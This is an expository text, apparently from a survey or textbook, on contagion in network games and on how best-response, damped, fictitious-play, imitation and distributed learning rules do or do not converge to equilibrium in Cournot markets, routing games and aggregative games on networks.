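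In *Contagion*, Morris (2000) asks when an action that only a few players take at first can spread to everyone through best responses. In his model, the population is infinite, and each player has a limited number of neighbours and chooses between actions 0 and 1. Action 1 is a best response when at least a share q of a player's neighbours choose it. The contagion threshold of a network is the largest q at which action 1 can spread from some finite group to the whole population.

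On a line, where everyone has two neighbours, the threshold is 1/2. If q is below 1/2, one neighbour is enough, so two adjacent players who choose action 1 convert the players on either side, then the next two, and so on. If q is above 1/2, a player needs both neighbours, and nobody else switches.

No network has a threshold above 1/2. Suppose that q is above 1/2 and that the initial group never switches back. Each new player who switches to action 1 has more neighbours who already play it than neighbours who do not, so each switch reduces the number of links between players who choose different actions. That number starts finite and cannot fall below zero, so the spread stops after finitely many switches.

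The payoffs determine q. For example, a player who chooses action 0 might receive 3 from each neighbour who does the same and 0 from each who does not, while action 1 always pays 2 per neighbour. Action 1 is then a best response when at least a third of the neighbours choose it, so it spreads along a line. Everybody ends up with the safer action, which pays 2 from each neighbour instead of the 3 they would get if everyone chose action 0.

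| Network | Contagion threshold |
|---|---|
| Line, two neighbours each | 1/2 |
| Square grid, four nearest neighbours | 1/4 |
| Square grid with diagonals, eight neighbours | 3/8 |
| Line of groups of three, with one link to each adjacent group | 1/4 |
| Hierarchy, two subordinates each | 1/3 |

On the plain grid, a player next to the flat edge of a block has one of its four neighbours in the block. With diagonals, three of its eight neighbours are in the block, so contagion gets easier even though every player has more neighbours. As the neighbourhood widens further, the contagion threshold approaches 1/2.

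Close-knit groups can stop contagion. Morris calls a group p-cohesive if every member has at least a share p of its neighbours inside the group. In the line of groups of three, two adjacent groups are together 3/4-cohesive, since each member has three neighbours inside and one outside. If everyone in both groups chooses action 0 and q is above 1/4, they will not switch, whatever the players outside choose.

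Both actions can then coexist in equilibrium. Morris proves that such equilibria exist whenever q lies between the contagion threshold and one minus that threshold, if the number of players within k steps of any player grows more slowly than exponentially in k. On the plain grid, they exist for every q between 1/4 and 3/4. The hierarchy does not meet the growth condition, because the number of subordinates doubles at each level.

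## Learning when everyone sees the same aggregate

The five-firm market has exactly one equilibrium, in which each firm produces 10. But firms that start at 11 and keep choosing their best response end up alternating between 0 and 30. Whether players reach an equilibrium depends on how they adjust, and the rules below can be compared on this market. After each round, every player sees the total and can work out m_i, the others' average.

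### Five rules

Let x_i(t) be player i's action in round t, and let

B_i(t) = max(0, a − K m_i(t))

be its best response to what the others did in that round.

- **Simultaneous best response.** All players switch at once, so x_i(t+1) = B_i(t).
- **Sequential best response.** Players take turns. One player switches to its best response to the others' current actions while the others stay where they are.
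- **Damped best response.** All players move a fraction θ of the way, so x_i(t+1) = (1 − θ) x_i(t) + θ B_i(t).
- **Gradient steps.** Each player moves by η times its marginal payoff, so x_i(t+1) = max(0, x_i(t) + η(a − x_i(t) − K m_i(t))).
- **Fictitious play.** Each player responds to the average of everything it has seen, so x_i(t+1) = max(0, a − K M_i(t)), where M_i(t) is the average of m_i(1), ..., m_i(t).

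The table gives output per firm when all five firms start at 11.

| Rule | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 11 | 8 | 14 | 2 | 26 | 0 | 30 |
| Damped, θ = 0.7 | 11 | 8.90 | 11.21 | 8.67 | 11.46 | 8.39 | 11.77 |
| Damped, θ = 0.5 | 11 | 9.50 | 10.25 | 9.88 | 10.06 | 9.97 | 10.02 |
| Damped, θ = 0.1 | 11 | 10.70 | 10.49 | 10.34 | 10.24 | 10.17 | 10.12 |
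| Fictitious play | 11 | 8 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Gradient steps don't need a separate row. In the reference example, when a − K m_i is not negative, the marginal payoff a − x_i − K m_i is the best response minus x_i, so a gradient step with η = 0.5 is the same as a damped step with θ = 0.5. When a − K m_i is negative, the two differ because the best response is 0. For example, if all five firms produce 20, a − K m_i is −10. The damped step moves each firm halfway to 0, to 10, while the gradient step moves it halfway to −10, to 5.

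Gradient steps also depend on the units of the payoff. Profits in the market are twice the reference payoffs, so a firm that follows the slope of its profit moves twice as far for the same η. A step size that works for payoffs in dollars can fail when the same payoffs are in cents, but a best response is the same in both.

### Why the firms overshoot

Suppose that nobody is at zero, and let e_i be the distance of player i's action from equilibrium. Under simultaneous best response, the new e_i is −K times the average of the other players' distances. Averaging over all players gives

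new average distance = −K × old average distance,

while the difference between any two players shrinks by the factor K/(N − 1). In the Cournot market, K is (N − 1)/2, so differences between firms halve in every round. The error that they share changes sign and grows or shrinks by the factor (N − 1)/2.

With two firms the factor is 1/2 and the market settles. With three it is 1, so if each firm's equilibrium output is 15 and all start at 16, they move to 14, then back to 16, and so on forever. With four it is 1.5 and with five it is 2. Reghinos Theocharis published this result in 1960, and the problem is usually named after him. Cánovas, Puu and Ruiz, in *The Cournot-Theocharis Problem Reconsidered*, point out that the economist Tord Palander had stated it in a more general form in 1939, in Swedish. Palander's condition for stability is that N − 1 times the slope of a firm's best response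 must be less than 1 in absolute value.

Neither of them asked what happens after the outputs reach zero. For five or more firms with equal costs, Cánovas and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on the starting total. If the total starts at exactly its equilibrium value, it stays there and the firms converge. Outputs of 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14, for example, become 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. From any other start, the market ends up alternating between zero and the output a monopolist would choose, which is 30 here. A randomly chosen start has zero probability of matching the equilibrium total exactly.

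Unequal costs can change the outcome, because only active firms contribute to the instability. In one of their examples, the price is 1 − X and three firms with a unit cost of 0.8 face one with a unit cost of 0.2. The low-cost firm ends up as the only producer, with a steady output of 0.4. If the other three have a unit cost of 0.5, the market cycles instead. Those three produce nothing in one round and 0.2 each in the next, while the low-cost firm alternates between 0.1 and 0.4.

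Firms that have watched the market swing between 0 and 30 for a while could be expected to notice the pattern. *Rational Expectations and the Cournot-Theocharis Problem* (Puu, 2006) works out what happens if they all do. Each firm responds to what the others did two rounds ago, expecting them to do it again. Odd and even rounds then form two separate sequences, each with its own swing, so output goes 0, 30, 30, 0 and repeats every four rounds. If the firms learn that pattern, output follows a new one that repeats every eight rounds.

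The only pattern that firms can learn in this way is the equilibrium itself. If outputs repeat every T rounds and each firm plays a best response to the outputs from T rounds earlier, then it is also playing a best response to the current outputs, so those outputs are a Nash equilibrium.

### Moving part of the way

Under the damped rule, each round multiplies the shared error by

(1 − θ) − θK = 1 − θ(1 + K).

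This is below 1 in absolute value when θ is below 2/(1 + K). In the Cournot market the limit is 4/(N + 1), or 2/3 for five firms, so play converges in the table with θ = 0.5 but not with θ = 0.7. With θ = 0.7 the swings grow until best responses reach zero, and output then alternates between about 4.7 and 15.8.

Setting θ = 1/(1 + K), which is 1/3 for five firms, removes the shared error in one round. Differences between firms take longer to disappear, because each round multiplies them by only 1 − θ/2. If the firms start with different outputs, convergence is fastest overall at θ = 4/(N + 2), where each round multiplies the size of both kinds of error by N/(N + 2). This factor is 5/7 for five firms but about 0.98 for a hundred, so a hundred firms need 35 rounds to halve their distance from equilibrium. They also need to keep θ below 0.04 to converge.

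Revising expectations about rivals gradually has the same effect as changing output in smaller steps. Ibrahim (2021) notes that when firms do this, the linear Cournot equilibrium stays stable as more firms join.

The market can also settle if some firms do not react. If three of the five always produce 10, the other two respond only to each other's errors, and the factor falls from 2 to 1/2. *On the stability of the Cournot equilibrium* (2011) studies such mixtures, including those where firms switch between rules over time, and obtains the threshold of three firms as a special case. *Local stability of the Cournot solution with increasing heterogeneous competitors* (2015) finds that when firms use different decision rules, adding competitors can even make the market stable under a wider range of conditions.

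Fictitious play is damping with a θ that shrinks over time. When all players act alike, the running average M(t) moves 1/(t + 1) of the way to the best response to M(t). For five firms, round t therefore multiplies the error in the average by 1 − 3/(t + 1). The factor is −1/2 in the first round and zero in the second, so the firms in the table reach 10 and stay there. According to a 1990 result by Thorlund-Petersen, fictitious play converges for any number of firms if best responses slope downwards and each firm's output lowers the price by more than it lowers marginal cost.

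With many firms, however, it can be slow to start converging. If a hundred firms with a = 30 all start at 1, above the equilibrium of 0.59, they produce nothing in the next round, then 5.25 each, then nothing for eight rounds while the average falls. Differences between firms also fade slowly. In the Cournot market they shrink roughly as one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving them takes four times as many rounds.

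Grammatico, Parise and colleagues (2014), in *Decentralized Convergence to Nash Equilibria in Constrained Deterministic Mean Field Control*, use these ideas for large groups such as fleets of electric cars. A coordinator broadcasts a signal z, each agent responds as if z were the average action, and the coordinator uses the true average of the responses to update z. When each agent chooses a single number and has the same quadratic cost, their conditions come down to the reaction strength:

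| Update of z | Converges if |
|---|---|
| Replace z with the new average | K is between −1 and 1 |
| Move z a fixed fraction of the way, any fraction below 1 | K is between −1 and 1, including both ends |
| Move z by fractions that shrink towards zero but add up to infinity | K is −1 or more |

The second row agrees with the bound 2/(1 + K), which is at least 1 for these values of K. For larger K, a fixed fraction still works if it is small enough, but the coordinator has to know K to choose it. Shrinking fractions avoid this problem but slow convergence. The conditions do not depend on each agent's limits, so cars with small and large batteries can take part in the same scheme.

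The agents treat z as fixed, so they converge to a Wardrop equilibrium. Grammatico and colleagues show that an agent's possible gain from accounting for its own effect on z shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Treating z as fixed lets the coordinator send everyone the same number, instead of N different numbers that give each agent the exact total of the others.

### Taking turns

If the five firms start at 11 and take turns, the first moves to 8. The others' total for the second firm is then 41, so it moves to 9.5, and the rest move to 10.25, 10.63 and 10.81. After three turns each, their outputs are 9.97, 9.71, 9.78, 10.01 and 10.27. Each firm can move all the way to its best response without damping.

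The difference is that each firm reacts to the corrections that others have already made. In the reference example, the potential function from the earlier sections is

P = a(x_1 + ... + x_N) − (x_1² + ... + x_N²)/2 − K/(N − 1) × (the sum of x_i x_j over all pairs).

When one player moves alone, P changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff, and a best response raises P by at least half the square of the distance moved. When K is positive, P is bounded above because no best response exceeds a. The moves must therefore shrink toward zero, so the players must get close to their best responses. When all players move at once, they can lower P together, even though each player's move would raise it if the others stood still.

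Taking turns leads to an equilibrium, but which one can depend on the starting point and the order of moves. The two players with K = 2 have equilibria at 10 each, or 30 for one and 0 for the other. If player 1 starts at 11 and player 2 at 10, and player 2 moves first, they alternately choose 8, 14, 2, 26, 0 and 30, so player 1 ends at 30 and player 2 at 0.

The same approach works in games without an exact potential by using the best-reply potentials that Jensen and others constructed. Kukushkin proves that players who best respond one at a time cannot return to an earlier point if each player's best response always moves in one direction as its aggregate rises. If every player has finitely many actions, the players must therefore reach an equilibrium after finitely many moves, whatever the order. With infinitely many actions, he notes, the absence of cycles guarantees little on its own,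 because a sequence of best responses can avoid repeating itself without approaching an equilibrium.

Even with complements, players again have to respond to the same aggregate, or their best responses can cycle. Suppose that three players choose whether to act, and that player 1 copies player 2, player 2 copies player 3 and player 3 copies player 1. More activity never makes anyone less willing to act, and there are two equilibria, one with everybody active and one with nobody active. But if only player 1 is active at first, the players can return to that state through six best responses: player 3 starts, player 1 stops, player 2 starts, player 3 stops, player 1 starts and player 2 stops.

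### Trial and error

All the rules so far require a player to calculate something from its payoff formula. Dindoš and Mezzetti (2006), in *Better-reply dynamics and global convergence to Nash equilibrium in aggregative games*, study players who only try out actions. In each round, a randomly chosen player tries one of its possible actions, also chosen at random. The player keeps the new action if it gives a higher payoff and otherwise returns to the old one.

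In the five-firm market with every firm producing 11, a firm's best response is 8, and any output between 5 and 11 is an improvement. If the firm draws an output between 0 and 30 at random, it has a one in five chance of finding an improvement. When it is only 0.1 away from its best response, the chance is one in 150, so it closes the remaining gap slowly.

The theorem covers almost all aggregative games with bounded actions, single-peaked payoffs, and best responses that fall by less than one unit when the others' total rises by one. The players converge to an equilibrium with probability one if, at each stable equilibrium, all best responses slope the same way, meaning that actions are substitutes for every player or complements for every player.

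"Stable" here refers to a smoother process in which each player moves continuously towards its replacement function r_i(X) instead of its best response. The two always lie on the same side of the player's current action, so this direction is also an improvement. Adding up the players' movements gives a single equation for the total,

dX/dt = r_1(X) + ... + r_N(X) − X,

which is 300 − 6X for the five firms. A single quantity that follows such an equation can only rise towards a resting point or fall towards one. It cannot cycle. The proof shows that random improvements will sooner or later follow a path close to this one, and that if the slopes agree, the players do not leave the equilibrium again once they are near it.

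Continuous movement towards the best response itself is harder to analyse. Dindoš and Mezzetti recall that Hahn claimed in 1962 to have shown that it converges for any number of Cournot firms. Al-Nowaihi and Levine found in 1985 that this claim was incorrect, and proved convergence for up to five firms.

The condition on slopes is necessary in some games. In a two-player example, both players choose numbers from −2 to 2. Player 1 wants to play the opposite of player 2's number, and player 2 wants to play a large multiple of player 1's number. The only equilibrium is 0 for each. If the multiple is 50 and player 1 is at 0.01, player 2's best response is 0.5, which gives player 1 a reason to move much further from 0. When the multiple is large enough, the players almost surely never converge, although they repeatedly come close to the equilibrium.

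The same players always reach an equilibrium if they choose from a fine enough grid of actions that includes zero, because they will eventually land on it by chance. The expected time grows without limit as the grid becomes finer. A simulation on a coarse grid could therefore make a rule appear to converge when in practice it does not.

Some results for large populations bound the time needed to find an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by changing action. Kearns and Mansour (2002) gave polynomial-time algorithms for computing and learning approximate equilibria of games in which each player chooses between two actions and can move the summary only slightly. Babichenko's *Fast convergence of best-reply dynamics in aggregative games* (2018) presents a best-reply rule that reaches an approximate equilibrium in a number of steps nearly proportional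 to the number of players. After that, the share of rounds in which the players are not at an approximate equilibrium is tiny, and it falls exponentially as the population grows. Even a small gain from changing action can be a large part of a small payoff, as in the earlier example of a hundred Cournot firms.

### Chaos on two roads

Damping is harder to get right when the size of the population changes, because a step that was small enough for a quiet road may be too large for a busy one. Suppose D thousand cars choose between two roads. Each thousand cars on road 1 adds 0.7 minutes to the trip there, and each thousand on road 2 adds 0.3 minutes. The two trips take equally long when the share of cars on road 1, s, is 0.3, whatever D is.

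The drivers learn by multiplicative weights, a standard rule in machine learning. In each round, the share on each road is multiplied by exp(−η × minutes on that road), and the two results are rescaled so that they add up to 1. This gives

new s = s / (s + (1 − s) exp(ηD(s − 0.3))).

Near the equilibrium, each round multiplies the distance from it by 1 − 0.21ηD. With η = 1, the drivers settle at the equilibrium if D is below about 9.5. With 12 thousand cars, the share on road 1 alternates between 6 and 54 per cent. With 20 thousand cars and 31 per cent of drivers starting on road 1, the share ends up in a three-round cycle of about 3 per cent, then 87 per cent, then almost zero.

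Li and Yorke proved in 1975 that if a continuous rule for updating a single number has a cycle of length three, it also has cycles of every other length and uncountably many starting points from which the path never settles into any cycle. Such behaviour is one of the standard definitions of chaos.

The average share on road 1 is still 30 per cent over the three rounds. Each round lowers the logarithm of s/(1 − s) by ηD(s − 0.3), and these changes must add up to zero over a full cycle, so the average of s is 0.3. But the average trip takes about 7.5 minutes, compared with 4.2 in equilibrium, because a crowded road delays many drivers, while few are on the empty road to benefit. Someone who looked only at average traffic would wrongly conclude that the drivers had learned the equilibrium.

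Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2020) proved in *The Route to Chaos in Routing Games* that this happens generally with two roads and linear travel times. For any fixed η, the rule is chaotic once demand is high enough, unless the equilibrium splits the cars equally. Bielawski and colleagues (2021) extended the result to a wider family of learning rules in *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games*. They also found games in which a stable equilibrium and chaos coexist, so drivers who start near the equilibrium stay there and others may never reach it.

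The trouble comes from the size of the steps. If the drivers adjusted continuously, the share on road 1 would fall whenever it was above 0.3 and rise whenever it was below, without jumping past it. Hadikhanloo and colleagues prove convergence for continuous best-reply dynamics, in which the population moves steadily towards its current best response, in all potential games and all smooth monotone games with a continuum of players. Congestion games with a continuum of drivers belong to both classes when delays rise smoothly with traffic. In discrete rounds, the two-road example stays stable if η shrinks enough as demand D grows to keep ηD below 9.5.

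### Imitators and best responders

Learning rules that converge can still converge to different outcomes. Ding, Weidenholzer and Zhang (2025), in *Evolving Rules*, compare two ways Cournot firms might choose their output. Best responders react to the others' last outputs, as above. Imitators copy whichever output earned the highest profit in the last round.

In their example, four firms face a price of 90 − X, and producing q units costs a firm q²/2. A firm's best response is 30 − m_i, so this is the reference example with a = 30 and K = 1, and each firm produces 15 at the Nash equilibrium. If every firm ignored its effect on the price, each would produce 18, the competitive (Walrasian) output. If they colluded, each would produce 10.

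| Output of each firm | Price | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|
| 10, collusion | 50 | 450 |
| 15, Nash equilibrium | 30 | 337.5 |
| 18, competitive | 18 | 162 |

With K = 1, simultaneous best response would cycle forever. Ding and colleagues avoid this by letting each firm revise its output only with some probability in each round. Because sometimes only one firm moves, Kukushkin's result for finite games ensures that best responders reach 15.

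Imitators end up producing 18. If all four firms produce 15 and one switches to 18 by mistake, the price falls to 27 and that firm's profit drops from 337.5 to 324. But the other three now earn only 292.5, so they copy it. The reverse mistake does not spread. If all four produce 18 and one cuts its output to 15, its profit rises from 162 to 202.5, but the others earn 216, so nobody copies it. Vega-Redondo proved in 1997 that when mistakes are rare, imitators spend nearly all their time at the competitive output.

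An imitator compares its profit with its rivals' profits, while a best responder compares its profit with what it could have earned. An action that lowers a firm's profit but lowers its rivals' profits more therefore appeals to an imitator but not to a best responder. Both groups have learned their rules, so an observer who sees the firms settle at 18 cannot conclude that 18 is a Nash equilibrium.

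Ding and colleagues then let firms change rules as well. From time to time, a firm compares the average profits that firms have earned with their current rules, and it may adopt one of the best-performing rules in use. All firms eventually use the same rule. Earlier work had suggested that this rule would be imitation, because imitators earn more than best responders in the same market.

The paper shows that best response can also win. Suppose all four firms have been imitators at 18 for several rounds, earning 162 each, and one switches to best response by mistake. It cuts its output to 12 and earns 216. The three imitators earn even more in that round, 270 each, but the average payoff to imitation still includes the earlier rounds at 162. If there were at least two of those, best response has the higher average, so the other firms may switch to it too and all four may end up at 15.

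If firms make mistakes less often when choosing a rule than when choosing an output, then in the long run either all firms imitate and produce 18 each, or all best-respond and produce 15 each. If the two kinds of mistake are equally common, imitators can also spend long periods at any other whole-number output from 0 to 60, including the collusive 10.

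## Learning from the neighbours' aggregate

On a network, player i sees only its own neighbour aggregate z_i, which is still the only number it needs from the other players to calculate its best response, max(0, a − K z_i). But the players no longer share a total, and an error can spread along the links in many patterns. Whether it dies out depends on the network and on when the players move.

Parise and Ozdaglar compare three kinds of timing. In continuous best response, every player moves continuously towards its current best response B_i, so x_i changes at the rate B_i − x_i. In the two discrete versions, players jump to their best responses, either in turn or all at once. The table shows how each version behaves in games with each of three properties. "Converges" means that the players reach the only equilibrium from any starting point.

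| Timing | Potential function with one strongly curved peak | Strongly monotone marginal costs | P-Upsilon condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Converges | Converges if each cost is quadratic in the player's own action | Converges |
| In turn | Converges | Can cycle | Converges |
| All at once | Can cycle | Can cycle | Converges |

### With and without a potential function

The previous section showed that in discrete time the potential function rises when players update in turn but can fall when they all update at once. In continuous time they also move together, but their effects on the potential add up at each instant, so it keeps rising until they reach its peak, which is the equilibrium.

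Games in which players affect one another unequally may have no potential function. For strongly monotone games, Parise and Ozdaglar therefore track a different quantity,

V = sum over i of [F_i(x)(x_i − B_i) − (x_i − B_i)²/2],

where F_i is player i's marginal cost. In the reference example, each term is exactly what player i would save by switching to its best response while the others stayed put. V is therefore zero only at an equilibrium. In continuous time, it falls at a rate of at least c times the sum of the (B_i − x_i)², where c is the constant in the definition of strong monotonicity. The players keep moving until nobody has anything left to save.

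This argument does not work for jumps, because one player's jump can increase how much the others would gain by moving. In the reference example, a best response is a gradient step of size 1. Strong monotonicity guarantees that gradient steps converge if they are small enough, and 1 may be too large.

### The P-Upsilon condition

The P-Upsilon condition requires an N × N matrix Υ (upsilon) to be a P-matrix, which means that Υ and every smaller matrix left after deleting some rows and the matching columns have positive determinants. The ith diagonal entry of Υ is the smallest rate at which player i's marginal cost rises with its own action. The off-diagonal entry in row i and column j is minus the largest absolute rate at which player j's action can change player i's marginal cost.

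For the two players with K_1 = 4 and K_2 = 0.1, whose marginal costs are not monotone, the rows of Υ are (1, −4) and (−0.1, 1). The determinant is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the condition holds. If player 2's action is off by one unit, player 1's best response is off by four, but if player 1's action is off by one unit, player 2's best response is off by only 0.1. If we measure player 1's errors in units of 6.3 and player 2's in units of 1, each player's new error is at most about 0.63 times the other's old one.

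Scutari and colleagues proved in 2014 that, whenever the condition holds, errors can be measured in units that make the largest error shrink by a fixed factor each time everybody has moved. This property is called a block contraction, where a block is the list of numbers that one player chooses. The order of moves therefore doesn't matter, and players can even update at random times and respond to outdated information.

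When all players have the same K, the condition is that |K| times the spectral radius of G is below 1. The row-sum test and the spectral-norm test both imply this condition, so a game that passes either converges under all three kinds of timing. The smallest-eigenvalue test does not imply it, because that test relies on actions being substitutes, whereas Υ contains only the sizes of the reactions and is the same for K = 2 as for K = −2.

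If players respond to the average of their neighbours, the spectral radius is 1 on every network, so the condition is |K| < 1. The extra links that raised the limit on K for a unique equilibrium do not relax this condition when all players jump to their best responses at once.

The table omits games of substitutes on a symmetric network that pass the eigenvalue test but are not strongly monotone, which can happen when players have different reaction strengths. For these games, Parise and Ozdaglar prove that players in continuous time return to the equilibrium if they start close to it, provided that no idle player is on the verge of starting. If best responses are straight lines, dividing each player's cost by its own K_i, as before, also gives the game a strongly curved potential, so continuous and turn-by-turn best responses converge from any starting point.

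### A unique equilibrium that players miss

The "can cycle" entries come from two small games. In the first, four players each respond to the sum of the other three, with a = 1 and K = 1/2. This is the four-firm Cournot market in smaller units. It has a potential function with one peak, its marginal costs are strongly monotone with c = 1/2, and its only equilibrium is 0.4 for each player. But an error that all four players share grows by half with each jump, as in the previous section. If they all start at 0.5 and jump together, they choose 0.25, 0.63, 0.06, 0.91, 0, 1, and then alternate between 0 and 1.

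The second game changes only player 1's reaction strength, from 1/2 to −3/2. Player 1 now wants to do more when the others do more, but the others still want to do less when player 1 does more. The constant c is still 1/2, but the game has no potential function. In equilibrium, player 1 chooses about 1.53 and the others choose about 0.12 each.

Suppose all four players start at zero and take turns. Player 1 moves to 1, and the others follow with 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Player 1 responds by raising its action to 2.31, and each of the others in turn then does best to return to zero. With the others at zero, player 1 returns to 1, and the cycle repeats forever.

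If all four players move all the way to their best responses at once, they end up in a three-round cycle in which player 1 chooses 1, 3.25 and 1, while each of the others chooses 0.5, 0 and 0. Play converges in this game under continuous best response, and also if all four players move only halfway to their best responses in each round.

### Four players on two networks

In the reference example with four players, a = 30 and K = 2, the game's properties depend on the network. On the complete network, where each player responds to the average of the other three, the game has a potential function with one peak and strongly monotone marginal costs, but it fails the P-Upsilon condition because K is above 1. On the ring, where each player responds to the average of two neighbours, the game fails P-Upsilon and also lacks the single-peaked potential and strong monotonicity. It has the three equilibria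 found earlier. In one, every player plays 10, and in the other two, one pair of opposite players plays 30 and the other pair plays 0.

The table shows where the players end up from two starting points, listing players 1 to 4 in order.

| Timing | Complete network, either start | Ring, from 12, 11, 12, 11 | Ring, from 12, 9, 12, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 30, 0, 30, 0 | 30, 0, 30, 0 |
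| In turn, player 1 first | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0, 30, 0, 30 | 30, 0, 30, 0 |
| All at once | All alternate between 0 and 30 | All alternate between 0 and 30 | 30, 0, 30, 0 |

On the complete network, the shared error doubles each time the players jump simultaneously, as it did for the five firms. When they move continuously, it shrinks at a rate of 3. Differences between players also shrink, but more slowly. The difference between the pair 1 and 3 and the pair 2 and 4 falls at a rate of 1/3.

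On the ring, opposite players do not react to each other. If both pairs of opposite players start above 10, they cut back and then overshoot together. If one pair starts above 10 and the other below, the first keeps raising its actions and the second keeps cutting its own, so simultaneous jumps take them straight to an equilibrium.

When players take turns, player 1 has an influence that it lacks in continuous time. Starting from actions of 12, 11, 12, 11, it responds to its neighbours' 11 by cutting its own action to 8. Players 2 and 4 then face less activity and expand, and they end up as the only active players, although players 1 and 3 started with higher actions. Changing only the updating schedule of a simulation can therefore reverse the agents' roles.

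### Responding to a filtered aggregate

Damping, which stopped the firms overshooting in the previous section, makes a player move only part of the way to its best response. A self-interested player may object, because it would do better by moving all the way. *Distributed convergence to Nash equilibria in network and average aggregative games* (Parise, Grammatico and colleagues, 2020) presents algorithms that damp the information instead. Each player keeps a smoothed record of what it has heard, called a signal, and always plays its best response to that signal.

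The 2015 version by Parise and colleagues sets out the steps of one round:

1. Each player averages its signal with its neighbours' signals, and repeats this ν_1 times.
2. Each player chooses the action that would be best if the result were its aggregate.
3. The players average these actions with their neighbours ν_2 times.
4. Each player moves its signal some or all of the way towards the average it has obtained.

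The weights players give one another form a matrix P whose rows sum to one, and ν = ν_1 + ν_2 is the number of exchanges per round. When ν_1 = 0, ν_2 = 1 and the signal is fully replaced, the algorithm is simultaneous best response. When each player chooses a single number, the conditions for convergence reduce to conditions on the reaction strengths K_i, which may differ between players.

| Step 4 | Exchanges before and after responding | Reaction strengths | Weights P |
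|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the signal | 0 and ν | Between −1 and 1 | Spectral norm at most 1 |
| Move a fixed fraction of the way | 0 and ν | Between −1 and 1, including both ends | Spectral norm at most 1 |
| Replace the signal | ν/2 and ν/2 | Below 0, but not below −1 | Symmetric |
| Move by fractions that shrink towards zero but add up to infinity | ν/2 and ν/2 | Any above 0 | Symmetric |

The spectral norm is exactly 1 if P is symmetric, or if its columns also sum to one.

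The fixed fraction matters when a reaction strength is exactly 1 or −1. On the ring of four with K = 1, suppose players 1 and 3 hold a signal of 10 and players 2 and 4 a signal of 15. They choose 20 and 15, so players 1 and 3 see an average of 15 and players 2 and 4 see 20. If they adopt these averages as their new signals, they choose 15 and 10 and then see 10 and 15, the signals they started with. If they instead move their signals only halfway, to 12.5 and 17.5, they choose 17.5 and 12.5. Each player then sees the signal it already holds, so this is an equilibrium.

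Opinion models reach the other end of the range, where K is −1, when a person has no attachment to an initial opinion and copies the average of the people they listen to. If three such followers listen to one another in a circle and start with opinions 0, 0.5 and 1, the opinions go round the circle forever. Under the filtered rule, which moves each person's signal only partway toward the new average, all three reach 0.5. Parise and colleagues simulated populations of up to 500 people on three kinds of network. When everybody had some attachment to an initial opinion, simultaneous best responses settled within about 14 rounds. When half were followers, the filtered rule needed up to about 80 rounds, and this number depended only mildly on population size.

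The last row of the table covers any game of substitutes, including the ring with K = 2, but the players may not end up at an equilibrium of the game in which payoffs depend on neighbours. With symmetric weights and an even number of exchanges, the average each player receives includes its own action. After two exchanges on the ring of four, player 1 has the average of its own action and player 3's, not that of its neighbours, players 2 and 4. If every player has a = 30, the rule with one exchange before responding and one after leads to 10 for everybody, which happens to be an equilibrium. If players 2 and 4 have a = 24 instead, it leads to 10 for players 1 and 3 and 8 for players 2 and 4, although player 1's best response to neighbours who choose 8 is 14. The rule is useful when payoffs depend on the average of all players' actions and the network is only a means of communication.

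### Using several exchanges to approximate the overall average

Several exchanges can bring each player's estimate close to the overall average. If P is symmetric, this works whenever repeated averaging brings all players to the same number. Plain neighbour averaging fails on the ring of four because the two pairs of opposite players swap their averages each time. Averaging does work on this ring if each player gives a weight of 1/3 to itself and to each neighbour, since the difference between the pairs then shrinks to a third of its size with every exchange.

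Suppose the four players use these weights and each player's payoff depends on the average of all four actions, with a = 30 and K = 2. Players 1 and 3 start with signals of 12, and players 2 and 4 with signals of 11. They exchange signals once before responding and once after, with fractions 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Players 1 and 3 then choose 7.3, 11.6 and 10.1 in the first three rounds, while players 2 and 4 choose 6.7, 11.4 and 9.9. All four converge to 10.

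In a finite group the result is an approximate equilibrium. Parise and colleagues prove that the most any player could gain by deviating is at most proportional to

1/N + √N μ^ν,

where μ measures how slowly averaging works on the network. The first term is there because players ignore their own effect on the average, and the second because their estimates differ. If μ stays the same as the population grows, the number of exchanges needed for a given accuracy rises only with the logarithm of N. On a ring, however, μ approaches 1. With 100 players and weights of 1/3 it is 0.9987, and reducing the differences to a tenth takes about 1,750 exchanges.

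Grouping buildings under companies can work better than a long ring. In a simulation of electricity demand over 24 hours, five companies each managed a group of buildings. Each company added up its buildings' demand, exchanged figures with the other companies in a ring, and then sent its buildings a price signal. The reaction strength K was 10, far too high for simultaneous best responses. With two exchanges per round, the results were similar to those with a central coordinator who sees the true average, and more exchanges gave smaller errors in fewer rounds. An earlier guarantee for heating and cooling systems in buildings required K to be at most 1/(N − 3), which is 0.01 for 103 buildings.

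A limit on the players' combined use, such as the capacity of a power line, makes the problem harder because each player's options depend on what the others do. *Dynamic Control of Agents playing Aggregative Games with Coupling Constraints* (Grammatico, 2016) handles such limits with a coordinator that observes the average and broadcasts a control signal, and proves convergence for any convex costs and constraints. The 2017 algorithm of Parise and colleagues needs no coordinator, but it reaches only an almost exact equilibrium.

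### Networks that change from round to round

So far the payoffs have stayed the same while the players learned. Al Taha, Rokade and Parise (2023), in *Gradient Dynamics in Linear Quadratic Network Games with Time-Varying Connectivity*, let the interaction network change. Before each round, the strength of each player's effect on every other player is drawn at random, independently of earlier rounds, so the equilibrium changes from one round to the next.

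Suppose that N players have a = 30 and K = 1, and that each of the other N − 1 players affects player i with probability 1/2 in any round. An active link has weight 1/(N − 1). On average, player i's aggregate is half the others' average action, so the equilibrium of the expected game satisfies x = 30 − x/2, which gives x = 20. With four players, even if the other three stay at 20, player i's best response is 30 when no links are active and 10 when all three are, so a player who always switched to its best response would never settle.

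Gradient steps that shrink over time average out this noise. Al Taha and colleagues require the step sizes to add up to infinity, so that players can reach the equilibrium from any starting point. The squares of the step sizes must have a finite sum, so that the effect of the noise dies out. Steps of 1/k in round k satisfy both conditions. If the expected network passes the spectral-norm test, the players' actions converge with probability one to the equilibrium of the expected game. Each player needs to know only its own payoff formula, its current action and the aggregate it has just faced.

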